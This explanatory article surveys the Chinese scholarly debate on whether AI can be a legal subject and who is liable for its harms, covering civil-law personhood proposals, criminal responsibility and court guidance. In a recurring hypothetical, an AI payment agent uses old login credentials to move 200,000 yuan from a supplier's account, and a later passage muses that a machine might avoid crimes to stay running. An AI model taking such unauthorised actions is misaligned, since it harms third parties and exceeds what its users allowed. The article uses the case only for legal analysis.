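# Chen Jinghui and the Chinese legal debate on AI legal status and liability

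## The question of AI legal status and Chen Jinghui's answer

Chinese legal scholars have argued since about 2017 over whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can be a legal subject (法律主体), and over who is liable for the harm it causes. A legal subject can hold legal rights and duties, unlike an object, which others own or use. Chen Jinghui (陈景辉) is a philosopher of law at Renmin University of China in Beijing. His view of AI's legal status has not been established, for reasons given below.

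The official text behind the debate is the development plan for a new generation of AI, which the State Council, China's central government, issued on 20 July 2017. The plan included a call to "clarify the legal subject of AI and the related rights, duties and responsibilities" (明确人工智能法律主体以及相关权利、义务和责任等). This line sets a task without granting AI any rights or legal status. Its wording is also loose, since the Chinese can mean either AI's own standing as a legal subject or the people and companies who count as the legal subjects wherever AI is used.

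Many scholars responded. Liu Yanhong (2019), in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判*, a polemic against much of the new literature, describes an explosion of criminal law writing on AI from 2017 and suggests that the plan may have set it off. Liu doubts that this writing has achieved much, and complains that it pairs "AI" with "law" arbitrarily and invents problems. Legislation has moved more slowly. In June 2026, *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in a Hong Kong bimonthly, still described China as strengthening its research on AI legislation, with drafting to follow.

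### Legal subjects without minds

Legal personality is the status of being a legal subject, which both human beings and companies have. Li Yongjun (2005), in *民法上的人及其理性基础*, a study of the person in civil law, explains its practical effect. Property acquired in a company's name belongs to the company, not its members, and the company's debts are its own. Scholars who recognise only human beings and legal persons such as companies as civil subjects treat partnerships differently. On their view, the partners jointly own whatever they acquire in the partnership's name and are jointly and severally liable for its debts.

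A company needs no mind to be a legal subject. Li attributes the view of the legal subject as a rational will to the influence of Kant and Hegel, and argues that the "rational person" of the civil codes was itself an abstraction that lawyers created to make the code a coherent system. Li finds no philosophical foundation for the legal status of companies. They are subjects because enacted law makes them so, and the justification is economic. Zhang Baohong (2014), in *权利能力的双重角色困境与主体资格制度重构*, similarly distinguishes a "purposive" ground for the status of human beings from an "instrumental" one for groups. Roughly, private law exists for the sake of people, and it recognizes groups as subjects because they are useful.

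Lawyers speak of a legal fiction (拟制) when the law treats something as if it were a person because this serves a purpose. The idea appeals to those who want to give AI a legal status without claiming that it thinks or feels. *人工智能法律拟制主体地位再探* (2024) argues that lawmakers construct new legal subjects by analogy with human beings and to serve human interests, and that AI can qualify on both counts, provided that the law also sets limits and supplies supervisors, property and rules on liability. Others propose an "electronic person" (电子人), a new kind of legal subject for autonomous AI systems. The comparison with companies is also common outside China. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, Chesterman (2020) observes that arguments for AI personality typically rest on usefulness and the example of corporations.

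The comparison with companies removes the objection that a thing without a mind can never be a legal subject, but it doesn't supply a reason for making AI one. The economic case for treating companies as legal subjects is specific to companies, so a supporter of AI personality has to show separately what people would gain from it.

### Status and liability

Whether an AI system is a legal subject is a separate question from who pays when it causes harm. If a delivery robot injures a pedestrian, a court could hold the manufacturer liable for a defect in the robot (product liability) or the operator liable for failing to take due care (fault liability). Neither requires the robot to be a legal subject. Legal personality would not by itself help the pedestrian either, because a robot that owned nothing could not pay damages, and the pedestrian would be better off suing the company that built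 it.

Shi Guanbin (2019), in *人工智能民事主体资格论*, sees no barrier in legal theory to making AI a civil subject, but no urgency in doing so while existing law can still solve the problems AI raises. For robots with no assets, Shi proposes a compulsory insurance fund modelled on a company's registered capital. Wang Liming (2018), in *人工智能时代对民法学的新挑战*, lists tort liability among the parts of civil law that need adjusting for AI, alongside personality rights, data property and intellectual property. Lawmakers could make these adjustments before deciding on AI's legal status, whatever they eventually decide. Criminal responsibility raises a further difficulty, since it requires an entity that can itself be guilty and be punished.

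### Chen Jinghui's work

This account of Chen rests on the abstract of one article, *法律人思维与法律观点* (Chen, 2024), published in *中国法学*. The article is about how lawyers think, and its abstract does not discuss AI. Chen may well have written about AI elsewhere, but the abstract provides no basis for attributing to him a view on AI's legal status, where legal inquiry into AI should begin, precaution against its risks or liability for its harms.

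In the article, Chen first rejects the common belief that lawyers must have a special way of thinking because they give the final judgment on whether other people's actions are lawful. Legal thinking has reasoning at its core, Chen argues, and reasoning is necessarily universal, so legal thinking cannot be unique to lawyers. Lawyers are set apart by the basis of their judgments. They must judge according to positive law, the law actually in force, and so must express the law's view of a matter rather than their own. Chen calls this the legal point of view.

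From this he concludes that the law must be "personified" (人格化), and he gives two grounds. The first is that the law can claim to be justified. The second is a condition he calls the nominalization of the rule of law, which the abstract does not explain.

The argument depends mostly on the step from "lawyers express the law's view" to "the law must be personified". A sceptic could reply that "the law's view" is shorthand for what statutes and other legal sources require, so lawyers can report it without treating the law as anything like a person. Chen's first ground looks like an answer to this objection, presumably because a claim to be justified seems to need someone or something to make it. But if the sceptic can explain that claim as one made by legislators and judges, the first ground fails.

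Chen's term for the personification of law, 法律人格化, differs by one character from 法律人格, the ordinary Chinese term for legal personality, but the ideas are unrelated. Chen is asking whether the law can have a point of view of its own, while the AI debate is about which entities can hold rights and duties under the law. His two grounds concern the law's claim to be justified and the rule of law, and they do not obviously apply to a machine. An argument that an AI system can have a point of view without having a mind because the law can would not be Chen's. A philosopher could accept everything in the paper's abstract and still take either side on whether a robot should be able to own property or be sued. Chen's discipline does not settle the matter either, since Chinese scholars who argue from legal theory have reached opposite conclusions about AI.

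## Arguments for and against making AI a person in civil law

Chinese civil lawyers have proposed several kinds of personhood for AI, from a full new category of legal subject to a fiction that applies only in particular situations. The proposals also differ on where an injured person's compensation would come from. *The Responsibility Anchor* (He, 2026) points out that the literatures on AI personhood, insurance and compensation funds all assume, without defending it, that there is something liability can attach to. Giving a robot legal status doesn't by itself provide this.

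### The electronic person

Guo Shaofei (2018) goes furthest, arguing in *“电子人”法律主体论* that the electronic person should be a legal subject alongside human beings and companies. The article, published in *Oriental Law* (东方法学), defines an electronic person as a machine or system that has features of human intelligence, acts autonomously and runs on electronic technology. This definition can include software without a body but excludes cash machines, which only carry out steps that people have set.

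Guo argues that the law should stop treating AI as an object because people no longer fully control it. Guo also appeals to history: the class of legal subjects has changed over time and has at points included animals and inanimate things, so it can include AI. This history shows that lawmakers can extend the class, but they did so for different reasons. Freed slaves had minds and interests that the law had ignored, while companies were useful to investors and their creditors. Supporters of the electronic person need to say which kind of reason applies to AI.

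The best-known precedent is a resolution on civil law rules for robots, which the European Parliament passed on 16 February 2017. In paragraph 59, Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several options, including the long-run creation of a special legal status, so that at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could be electronic persons responsible for making good the damage they cause. The resolution created no such persons. It also described robots' autonomy as purely technological, as Wang Chunmei and Wang Jingjing (2022) note in *人工智能体私法人格制度构设*, so the resolution is poor evidence that robots have anything like a will.

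Guo's other precedents are weaker. Japan entered the robot seal Paro in a household register in 2010, with its inventor as the father. In 2016 the US road safety regulator told Google that its self-driving system could count as the "driver" under federal law, but Google had asked only how vehicle safety standards applied. Saudi Arabia made the robot Sophia a citizen in 2017, but Shi Guanbin says its developers had staged the intelligence it showed in interviews.

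Guo's economic argument concerns transaction costs, meaning the effort people spend on finding information, bargaining and supervising a deal. For example, a care robot might detect that supplies are low and order good-quality household goods at a high price, which the patient considers a bad buy. If the robot is an object, the patient bears all the consequences of the order. Guo expects patients in this position to lose trust in the robot and spend more effort checking it. If the robot is an electronic person, it can act as the patient's agent, and the rules of agency determine who has to pay. Guo expects this to reduce total costs markedly.

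Agency rules wouldn't necessarily release the patient, though. An agent's purchase binds the principal when it falls within the agent's authority, and a robot with a general instruction to keep the cupboards full probably has authority to buy expensive soap. The patient avoids paying only if the robot exceeded its authority and the seller had no good reason to think otherwise. The seller must then bear the loss or claim against the robot, which would need its own money. A spending limit that the robot communicates to sellers would also protect the patient, without making the robot a person.

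For harm to third parties, Guo proposes two layers of legal subjects. The electronic person is the first layer, and those responsible for it are the second. They bear indirect, reduced liability, which Guo regards as an incentive for developing AI. As a partly moral argument for this, Guo treats a driverless car's choice between its passengers and pedestrians as the car's own, even though people designed the algorithm, because otherwise the designers would face endless liability.

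Guo concedes that the property rights and liability rules for electronic persons still have to be created. Until they exist, damages can only come from the people and companies in the second layer, so reducing their liability reduces what the victim can recover.

### Proposals for a more limited status

Other supporters would grant AI only some of the rights and capacities of a legal subject. According to Sun Zhanli's summary in *智能机器人法律人格问题论析* (2018), Yuan Zeng argues that AI can act independently but can bear the consequences only to a limited extent. Yuan therefore proposes combining limited personhood with special liability rules and compulsory insurance.

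Wang Chunmei and Wang Jingjing propose a "technical person" (技术人), and criticise Guo's electronic person as too broad because it includes electronic systems as well as machines. A technical person would gain its status by registration and could enter property relations but not family ones. It would work much like an unincorporated organisation. Its owner or manager would contribute assets, with no compulsory minimum, and would cover any shortfall when those assets ran out. Lawmakers could cap that second payment, but the victim would then bear any loss still uncovered. Without a cap, the only effect on compensation is that the technical person's assets are used before the owner's or manager's.

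Shi's proposal, which is more detailed about money, would make a robot a new kind of civil subject that also remains property. Its owner would hold its earnings and could dispose of them. Each robot would leave the factory with compulsory liability insurance, and the sum insured would serve as its initial assets. If the robot injured someone, compensation would come first from the insurance and then from the robot's earnings. The owner could then insure it again. A robot that no insurer would cover could no longer take part in civil life, and an owner who let it continue anyway would be jointly liable for all the consequences.

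Suppose a robot with 500,000 yuan of insurance cover and 100,000 yuan in earnings causes a pedestrian 800,000 yuan of harm. The insurer pays 500,000 and the earnings cover another 100,000, leaving 200,000 unpaid. An earlier version of the plan, in Shi's *论智能机器人创作物的著作权保护* (2018), adds the insurance to product liability, so the pedestrian could still pursue the manufacturer if a defect caused the accident. The earnings are the least reliable part of the scheme because the owner may dispose of them, so the 100,000 could be gone before the accident. Company law restricts what shareholders can take out to prevent much the same problem, but Shi's outline has no equivalent rule.

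Two proposals from 2024 would put a human in charge of the AI. Sun Na (2024), in *确立人工智能法律主体地位的再思考*, would use a legal fiction to treat AI as a person with limited capacity for civil acts, the category that covers older children, and would place it under a guardian. The abstract doesn't specify who would pay damages. If the ordinary Chinese rule for guardians applied, damages would come first from the ward's property and the guardian would pay the rest, so the guardian of an AI with no property would pay all of them. *人工智能法律拟制主体地位再探* proposes a supervisor instead, and its abstract doesn't specify a source of funds either.

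The most limited proposals would give AI legal status only in certain situations or at a certain stage of its development. *论机器人的法律人格* (2018) keeps AI an object in principle and would treat it as a subject, by fiction, only in particular circumstances. Sun Zhanli expects the law to take three approaches in turn. For now AI is a tool, the people behind it are liable, and existing law should cover it with as few changes as possible. When a court's software files a case automatically, for instance, the act is still the court's. Once people no longer fully control a system, the law might give it particular rights. Sun Zhanli's example is copyright in the poems of Microsoft's chatbot Xiaoice, though in practice this would put the poems in the public domain. If strong AI arrives, the law would have to grant it personality by fiction. Sun Zhanli calls property the material basis of a subject's liability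 but doesn't say who would supply it at that last stage.

### The case for keeping AI an object

For now, Wang Liming opposes legal personhood for AI, but would reconsider if robots one day matched or surpassed human thinking. Wang argues that robots began as man-made objects and that their algorithms determine what they do. They lack the independent thought of human beings and can't yet hold rights and duties on their own. When a robot injures someone, Wang thinks its creator or manager should be liable under existing law. Wang also asks where a robot's assets would come from if the law made the robot itself liable.

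In *人工智能体法律主体地位的法理反思*, Feng Jie (2019) goes further and rejects personhood for strong AI as well. Feng Jie argues that a legal subject must have both the legal qualification to hold rights and duties and a capacity of will. Will is required because the subject has to know of a right and choose whether to exercise it, and has to foresee the penalty for breaching a duty and adjust. Will alone is not sufficient, because slaves had it and the law still refused them the qualification.

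Feng Jie explains a company's legal status by attribution (归入), because a company has no will of its own. When a director signs a lease in the way the company's charter provides, the law treats the signature as the company's. The will comes from human beings, and the company's rights and duties ultimately belong to its members as a group. A robot isn't made up of human beings, and no human being acts as its organ. It acts by itself and the law attributes the results to people, whereas a director acts and the law attributes the results to the company.

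Feng Jie therefore puts robots closer to animals. A chimpanzee beaten for snatching another's banana learns that snatching has bad results, but not that it ought not to snatch. Feng Jie thinks that a robot's algorithm likewise links actions to consequences without any concept of "ought". Treating a pet as a legal subject would also let its owner set aside a small sum as the pet's property and refuse to pay a bitten passer-by more than that. Guo rejects the animal comparison because AI interacts with people more closely than animals do, takes a larger part in social life and may come closer to being equal to people. But closeness to people doesn't show that a machine recognises duties, and it wouldn't stop an owner from using a small fund to limit liability.

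The requirement of will is hard to apply to human beings who lack it. Shi points out that the law counts people with no capacity for civil acts as civil subjects, though it is hard to credit them with much intellect. Feng Jie could reply that a guardian's acts count as the ward's, and does compare a company's organs to the legal representative of someone without capacity. But this reply helps Sun Na's case, because if a guardian's will can stand in for an infant's, a human supervisor's will could presumably stand in for an AI system's. The infant differs from the AI system because private law exists for the sake of human beings, and this belongs to Feng Jie's condition about legal qualification. So the case against AI personhood rests less on will than Feng Jie suggests, and more on whether people would gain anything from it.

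Technical change has also made the claim about "ought" harder to assess. Feng Jie's example is a sentencing aid that matches the features of a case to past outcomes. Sun Na starts from generative AI and argues that it has its own capacity for thought and understanding. A chatbot can explain why a contract obliges someone to pay. Feng Jie could answer that producing the explanation isn't the same as recognising the obligation, but then the machine's behaviour can't show whether it recognises the obligation. Guo, by contrast, holds that outward behaviour is enough and the inner mechanism doesn't much matter.

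Feng Jie also rejects limited personhood as a halfway status, arguing that something either is a legal subject or isn't, however few rights it has. The logic is sound, but it does little to weaken the proposals, because Shi, Wang Chunmei and Wang Jingjing could describe their robots as full legal subjects with few rights.

### How far the company analogy goes

Supporters can accept most of what Feng Jie says about companies. Shi argues that companies have always been tools people use to make money, and that making them legal subjects never lowered the standing of human beings. A robot could be both a subject and a tool in the same way. This argument answers the worry about human dignity, but it doesn't show that a robot would do what a company does as a legal subject.

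Feng Jue, in *自動走行車による事故の責任分担時の財産基礎*, a paper for a Japanese-Chinese symposium, applies that point to self-driving cars. Feng criticizes a proposal that makers, developers and drivers set up a fund to serve as the assets of a smart car, which would have personality as a legal instrument. A company pools money from many investors and puts it to productive use, and that benefit to society justifies shielding the investors' other property from the company's creditors. Giving every car its own assets would instead divide money into small pools that sit unused until an accident.

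If an operator runs 1,000 cars and each year one of them causes an accident that costs 1 million yuan, insurance costs about 1,000 yuan per car a year, before the insurer's expenses. To give victims the same protection from separate assets, every car would need 1 million yuan of its own, or 1 billion yuan in all. Feng Jue's objection doesn't apply to Shi's scheme, which relies on insurance, but in that scheme the insurance protects victims and the robot's legal personality adds little.

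Some writers instead compare AI to the sons and slaves of a Roman household. The head of the household could give a son or slave a fund, the *peculium*, to trade with, and was liable for the resulting debts only up to its value. Feng Jue replies that sons and slaves were human beings who could reason, and that they used the fund actively in trade. A single operator can manage a fleet of self-driving cars more cheaply than each car can manage its own affairs, so Feng Jue sees no reason to complicate the law for the less efficient arrangement, even though a car that earns fares and consumes electricity might seem to trade as well.

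Feng Jue is also wary of replacing liability with a compensation fund modelled on the American fund for vaccine injuries. Adverse reactions to vaccines are rare and spread fairly evenly, so that fund's income and costs are predictable. A software fault or cyberattack could disable many cars in one area at once, so a fund for cars would tend to hold too much money or too little. Feng Jue adds that liability pushes manufacturers to make cars safer. But simultaneous failures are also a problem for ordinary insurers, which weakens the case for relying on insurance alone.

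### What personhood would add

Feng Jie considers three ways to pay for the harm robots cause. Owners, makers or users could pay directly, or they could set up a compensation fund, which would be a legal person. Alternatively, the law could require insurance, as it does for motor vehicles. None of these makes the robot a legal subject. According to *新时代信息化发展需求与日本法对应* (2025), Japanese civil law broadly takes this approach, rejecting AI personhood and spreading the risk through product liability, strict liability for dangerous activities and insurance.

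Contracts don't seem to require personhood either. American model laws on electronic commerce let "electronic agents" form contracts, but Sun Zhanli notes that these laws don't define such programs as persons. Wang Chunmei and Wang Jingjing cite an American case in which the defendant used false requests to get into a telephone company's long-distance network. The court treated the automated network as the company's agent, or something similar, and attributed the network's reliance on those requests to the company. In copyright, Shi would treat a robot's work as the indirect creation of the robot's owner, whether or not the robot is a legal subject.

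Personhood could limit an owner's liability, but an owner can already put a fleet of robots into a limited company, and lawmakers can cap liability by statute. Personhood might also give the victim a defendant who is easy to identify. Wang Liming admits that a victim may struggle to find out who developed a robot's program, since several parties may have worked on it together. A registered robot with its own insurance would solve that problem, but so would a right to claim directly from the robot's insurer.

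Personhood would matter most for an AI system that earned money and kept it, with no owner to sue. Feng Jie allows for this case, saying that the people behind a robot are responsible for it unless the robot itself can profit from what it does. Shi's robots are not such systems, since their owners hold what they earn, and neither is the technical person, whose profits go to its owner or manager.

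### Citations of Chen Jinghui

Wang Chunmei and Wang Jingjing cite a 2018 article by Chen whose title is a question about where the legal challenge of AI should begin. They cite it only for the point that AI can find and sort large numbers of similar past judgments, derive a model from them and apply it to a new case, so that similar cases are decided alike. They use this to illustrate AI as a legal expert, and they don't say whether Chen would make AI a legal subject. Feng Jie, Feng Jue, Sun Zhanli and Wang Liming don't cite Chen in their articles, and neither does Shi in the 2019 article.

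## Whether an AI system can commit a crime

Insurance can compensate a robot's victim even if nobody was at fault, but a criminal conviction normally requires guilt. Chinese law recognises human beings and organisations such as companies as subjects of criminal responsibility (刑事责任主体), which means they can be guilty and can be punished. Criminal lawyers disagree over whether AI could also qualify.

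Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its bank account and tells it to pay the month's invoices. The account is short, so the agent uses login details from an old email to transfer 200,000 yuan from a supplier's account to the company's. Nobody at the company or at the agent's developer intended this. Theft in Chinese law requires an intention to take someone else's property, so an employee or engineer who was merely careless isn't guilty of it. It therefore seems that either the agent committed the theft or nobody did.

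### Liu Xianquan's case for punishing strong AI

Liu Xianquan (2019), a professor of criminal law in Shanghai, thinks a sufficiently advanced machine could be guilty of a crime. In *人工知能時代における刑事責任の変遷*, the Japanese translation of his article, he divides robots into three generations. Ordinary robots, such as cash machines, only carry out their programming. Weak AI can learn but has no will of its own. Strong AI (强人工智能), which did not yet exist when he wrote, would act on its own consciousness and will, outside its programming. He puts the "human" share of an ordinary robot at 10 to 30 percent, of weak AI at 50 to 70 percent and of strong AI at 90 percent or more, but doesn't explain how to measure this share.

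Liu Xianquan mainly argues that responsibility for an act belongs to whoever willed it. A machine that acts within its designed program carries out the will of its developer or user, so they are responsible. If strong AI acted on its own will, he argues, punishing only the developer or user would be a mistake, because they didn't make the decision. Criminal responsibility also requires the ability to recognise and control one's actions. Liu expects strong AI to have both abilities. It would perceive the facts through sensors, judge them by the ethical and legal rules in its program, and decide for itself whether to act.

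The line between acts inside and outside the program is hard to apply to systems that learn. Engineers don't write a rule for each thing a trained model does, so much of its behaviour is literally outside its program. Liu Xianquan can't mean "outside the program" in this sense, since he counts systems that use deep learning as weak AI. He also requires the act to come from the machine's own will, and exceeding instructions doesn't prove that it did. The agent that took the supplier's money may only have been pursuing its user's goal in a way nobody foresaw. Liu offers no test for distinguishing this from an act of the machine's own will.

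Liu Xianquan applies the ordinary rules of intent and negligence to weak AI. A developer who builds a machine to commit crimes is guilty of an intentional offence, and so is a user who knowingly uses it for that purpose. If a developer carelessly leaves a flaw and a user deliberately exploits it, the user may be guilty of committing the crime through the machine, and the developer may be guilty of a negligent offence. If the limits of technology made the harm unforeseeable, it was an accident and nobody is guilty. Liu wants a demanding professional standard of care for designers, but he accepts that negligence is a crime only where a statute makes it one.

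He proposes different punishments for strong AI with and without a body. If a program has no body, courts could delete the data it used to commit the crime, modify the program to bring it back under human control, or delete it entirely, which he compares to the death penalty. Courts could confine a robot with a body and install ethical and legal rules in it during its sentence, or destroy it if it could not be reformed. Robots could be fined only if the law let them own property.

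Some scholars object that none of China's existing penalties fits a machine. Liu Xianquan replies that lawmakers first decide what is a crime and then find a penalty for it. China's 1979 Criminal Law left out organisations partly because its main penalties, such as imprisonment, could not apply to them. As crime by organisations grew, lawmakers brought organisations under the law and adapted the penalties. This answers the objection about existing penalties, but it doesn't show that deleting a program would punish anyone.

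Liu Xianquan also defends preparing for strong AI before it exists. He argues that the preparation would be unnecessary but harmless if strong AI never arrives, whereas people may lose control of it if it arrives before the law is ready. He relies on Stephen Hawking's warnings to judge how likely such machines are, and he discounts reassurance from business leaders because they have an interest in avoiding regulation. But Hawking was a physicist who warned about losing control of powerful machines, and a machine could be dangerous in that way without being capable of guilt.

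His later work treats strong AI as a nearer prospect. Liu Xianquan (2024), in *生成式人工智能的发展与刑事责任能力的生成*, still classes ChatGPT and similar systems as weak AI, but argues that lacking life, a human brain or a suitable penalty does not rule out criminal responsibility. He suggests that these systems, like human beings, may be subject to moral laws as well as natural ones, and infers that they may have free will. This shows only that free will is possible, and a court would need more than that to convict.

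In *人工智能迭代发展对财产犯罪刑事责任的影响* (August 2026), Liu Xianquan described the present as a transition from weak to strong AI. He now holds that generative AI can perform labour that creates property, though it can't yet own that property. He thinks the law should gradually recognise robots as subjects of both rights and responsibility in the era of strong AI. For current trading systems, however, he still looks for a guilty person. His article on market manipulation, *人工智能时代滥用技术优势交易行为的刑法规制* (2026), proposes screening for abnormal trades first and then checking the technology for evidence of what the trader intended.

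### Ye Liangfang's reply

In *人工智能是适格的刑事责任主体吗？* (2019), Ye Liangfang quotes an earlier article by Liu Xianquan and Hu Hejia and rejects its conclusion. Ye also criticises other opponents of AI responsibility for arguing only that today's systems fall short, which allows that later ones may qualify. Ye argues that no AI can ever be a subject of criminal responsibility, because strong AI with a human-like mind is impossible. The argument has three parts, about cognition, consciousness and emotion.

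Ye argues that AI cognition is powerful only in single domains. The programs that beat champions at chess and Go relied on large amounts of data and fast search, which Ye compares to winning a spelling contest with a team looking up the words. People also know without being taught that a full paper cup needs a different grip from an empty one, but Ye thinks a machine would need a database for every such fact. Ye's claim is now out of date, because a single general-purpose model can translate, write software, prove new theorems and answer everyday questions about cups of water, though handling the cup is a separate problem for robotics.

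Ye's case mostly stands without this argument. Ye accepts that AI may one day match or exceed people in recognising what they are doing, but maintains that its capacity for control will stay at zero because it has no consciousness and therefore no free will. A model could excel at law and still have no free will, so better performance across many domains is not enough to answer the second objection.

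Ye argues against several ways of giving a machine consciousness. In Ye's view, the brain is too complex to copy, a machine that imitated a child's curiosity would still be computing, and a person whose brain is connected to a computer still controls the computer through one-way commands. Ye thinks that even if scientists discovered how consciousness arises, they could not install it in a machine, because human consciousness develops as a person grows up and a machine has no childhood. But the way human consciousness develops doesn't show that all consciousness must develop like that. Ye also stresses how little scientists know about the origins of consciousness, which makes it hard to be sure that machines can never have it.

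Ye also argues that it is contradictory to believe that a machine could choose freely and that people could always turn it off. These beliefs are compatible, since a guard can lock up a prisoner without depriving the prisoner of a will. Ye makes a stronger point in noting that a driverless car does nothing until a person starts it, but this describes present cars and doesn't establish a limit on future machines.

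Ye's claim of permanent impossibility is therefore unproven. A court would still need positive evidence that a machine has a will before convicting it, and Liu Xianquan's work doesn't explain what would count as such evidence. *AI刑事责任主体否定论的法理与哲理证成* (Feng Wenjie and Li Yongsheng, 2020) also rejects responsibility for strong AI, describing it as a machine that runs on electricity and people can control. This description excludes the case Liu Xianquan considers, in which the machine acts outside human control.

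The third objection is that a machine can't feel punishment. Ye relies on Jeremy Bentham, who held that pleasure and pain govern human conduct, and on the German jurist Feuerbach, who held that the law deters people by threatening something worse than the frustration of not committing the crime. Ye argues that a machine gets no pleasure from crime and doesn't fear punishment, so the threat of deletion has no effect on it. Ye thinks emotional modelling would only imitate feeling. Medieval European courts tried animals, including rats that ate a parish's barley, but Ye considers this a poor precedent because a rat couldn't connect the trial with what it had done.

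Jia Jian (2021), in *被害者視角*, a monograph mainly about AI as a victim of crime, answers that punishment need not cause bodily pain. Jia mentions bans on certain activities and a proposal to switch off an AI that commits a minor offence for a week. Deterrence may not require emotion, since a machine might avoid crimes that led to its shutdown if staying in operation helped it reach its goals. Blame is harder to separate from emotion, because a week's shutdown seems to matter only to an offender that minds being switched off.

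Ye's treatment of companies fits this analysis. A company feels nothing either, but Ye argues that a fine on a company falls on its shareholders, who then have a reason to improve its management. Human beings also made the decision that led to the crime. Liu Xianquan replies that strong AI, with a will of its own, would resemble a human being more closely than a company does. This would be a good reply if strong AI had such a will, so the dispute again depends on whether it would be conscious.

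### Liu Yanhong's objection to the research

Liu Yanhong doubts that criminal lawyers should be debating whether an AI system can commit a crime. Much of the literature starts from machines that are merely automated, such as the robot that killed a worker at a German Volkswagen plant in 2015. That robot had no independent judgement, and lawyers could treat the death like any other industrial accident. Liu Yanhong says the same of cash machines, which China has used since 1987. Lawyers were debating whether someone could deceive a cash machine before anyone called it an AI problem.

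Liu Xianquan is not named in this criticism, but it is relevant to his work. He argues that using another person's bank card at a cash machine is fraud, because it deceives the machine, which does the checking a clerk would otherwise do. He classes Xu Ting's case as theft. In 2006 Xu exploited a faulty machine to withdraw more than 170,000 yuan from an account holding about 170. Liu Xianquan called cash machines "ordinary robots" in 2019 and "ordinary AI robots" in 2026. The new label makes no difference to the distinction between fraud and theft, which supports Liu Yanhong's complaint about unnecessary talk of AI. But this doesn't settle how to treat agents that choose their own steps, because they are not automated in the way a cash machine is.

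Liu Yanhong also rejects the proposed punishments, on grounds that don't depend on machines lacking consciousness. Service centres routinely delete data, change programs and scrap devices, and judge the work only by whether the repair succeeds. Calling these operations a sentence adds no condemnation, and technical rules for makers and users could require them without a trial. This seems right for a machine with no feelings, since a court order to fix the company's payment agent would protect suppliers just as well without a conviction. If a machine had a will and interests of its own, however, forcibly rewriting it would need a justification that repairing a phone doesn't.

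Liu Yanhong argues that preparing laws early is no safer than waiting. The same case for preparation would require laws for aliens, Liu argues, and a machine more intelligent than people might not accept their rules. Unused laws also waste legislative effort. Yu Chong, in *刑事合规视野下人工智能的刑法评价进路*, similarly criticises "science-fiction criminal law" and wants courts to judge the conduct of developers. Yu would also give companies preventive duties to make their algorithms explainable and the data behind AI decisions transparent.

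Even this approach requires some additions to existing doctrine. In *论人工智能缺陷产品生产者的刑事责任* (2020), Huang Chenchen proposes prosecuting makers of defective AI mainly for producing goods that fail safety standards, but notes that China had no complete set of standards for AI products. Opaque algorithms also make causation harder to prove. After sale, a maker that can disable or repair a product remotely may be criminally liable for failing to do so. Huang would excuse the maker if nobody could have discovered the defect with current technology, or if the user ignored a public warning.

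Liu Yanhong says that many of these issues are not "challenges to the law" at all, and cites Chen's 2018 article on where the challenge should begin in a footnote to that claim. Liu Yanhong would begin with existing doctrine and ask how it applies to new situations. Liu Yanhong doesn't explain Chen's answer in the footnote or indicate whether the citation is meant as support or contrast, so the footnote can't be used to compare their views. Neither Liu Xianquan's 2019 article nor Jia's monograph cites Chen.

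### Wu Yisen's middle position

Wu Yisen (2025), in *人工智能犯罪归责的行为主体论路径*, tries to avoid choosing between treating AI as an offender and treating it as a tool. Wu objects that the first theory can't determine when AI becomes responsible, and that the second doesn't deal adequately with autonomous behaviour. Wu proposes separating the entity that performs a criminal act from the entity that can be guilty of it. For example, a young child who takes a wallet because an adult asked for it performs the act but is too young to be criminally responsible.

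Wu then argues that an actor need not be human under Chinese criminal law. The argument relies on the social theory of action, which defines an act by its social meaning. In Wu's version, an AI's behaviour counts as an act if the AI has autonomous awareness at the time and the behaviour is equivalent to human conduct in social significance. Moving money out of a supplier's account would probably meet the second condition, because it has the same effect whether a clerk or an AI agent does it.

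Once AI counts as an actor, courts can apply the rules for crimes involving several participants, including those on participants who go beyond the common plan, on negligent supervision, and on when one person may rely on another to behave properly. Until lawmakers allow AI to be held criminally responsible, the people or companies behind it would be vicariously liable, meaning liable for what the AI has done. Wu expects this analysis to identify each party's share of responsibility more accurately.

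The requirement of autonomous awareness weakens the theory as a compromise. If it means consciousness, Wu faces the same problem of proof as Liu Xianquan. If it means only that a system monitors and adjusts its own behaviour, many current agents may qualify, but it is then less clear why the law should treat them as actors rather than complicated tools. Vicarious liability also conflicts with the principle that people are guilty only for their own wrongdoing, unless the court finds some fault in the person behind the AI.

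### Who is guilty when the agent takes the money

Liu Xianquan's answer depends on the kind of AI the payment agent is. If it is weak AI, nobody is guilty of theft because nobody intended the transfer. If it acted on its own will, the agent is guilty, and a court could order its program changed or deleted. The company's staff would share the guilt only if they took part. Liu describes 2026 as a time of transition, but this doesn't make clear which of these rules should apply to an agent in use today.

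Ye would never convict the agent, and would look instead at the duties of designers, makers, sellers and users, none of whom is guilty of theft without intent. Liu Yanhong would apply existing law to the same people and treat any change to the agent as a repair. A conviction would be easier if an employee had told the agent to find the money "by any means", knowing that it had stolen from suppliers before, because the employee might then have intended the theft. Under Huang's argument about remote control, the developer might also be liable for failing to act if it knew about earlier thefts and left the agent running.

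Wu would say that the agent took the money but could not be guilty, and would then examine how the company and the developer contributed. The rule on exceeding a common plan would normally help the company, since the agent was told only to pay invoices. Vicarious liability could instead make the company answer for a theft that nobody there wanted. If Wu first required intent or negligence on the company's part, the outcome would be close to Ye's. On any of these views, the supplier could recover the 200,000 yuan from the company in a civil claim for unjust enrichment.

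## What Chinese courts and lawmakers have done

China has no general AI law, so its courts use the Civil Code and other existing statutes to decide who is liable for harm involving AI. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court gave them national guidance that places liability on the people and companies that develop, provide or use an AI system, not on the system itself.

### Progress towards an AI law

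In its legislative plan for 2023, the State Council, China's central government, listed a draft AI law that it was preparing to submit to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature. Zheng Zhifeng notes this in Yang Jianjun and colleagues' *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), a set of short essays by specialists in AI law. In September 2026, the Supreme People's Court noted that no such law had yet been passed.

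Official language has become more specific since 2017, when the State Council's plan called ambiguously for clarifying the "legal subject of AI". In the part of the current five-year plan that the Supreme People's Court quoted in September 2026, the government instead promises to explore rules on who owns AI output and on the rights and responsibilities of developers, operators and users, all of whom are people or companies.

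Senior legal scholars continue to call for an AI law. MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025) covers an appeal that Shi Jianzhong, a government adviser, made in the official *Legal Daily*. In September 2026, Li Shuguang, dean of law at Tianjin University, called for faster work on a Basic AI Law, according to *专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题* (2026), a report in a science newspaper. Neither appeal came with an official timetable.

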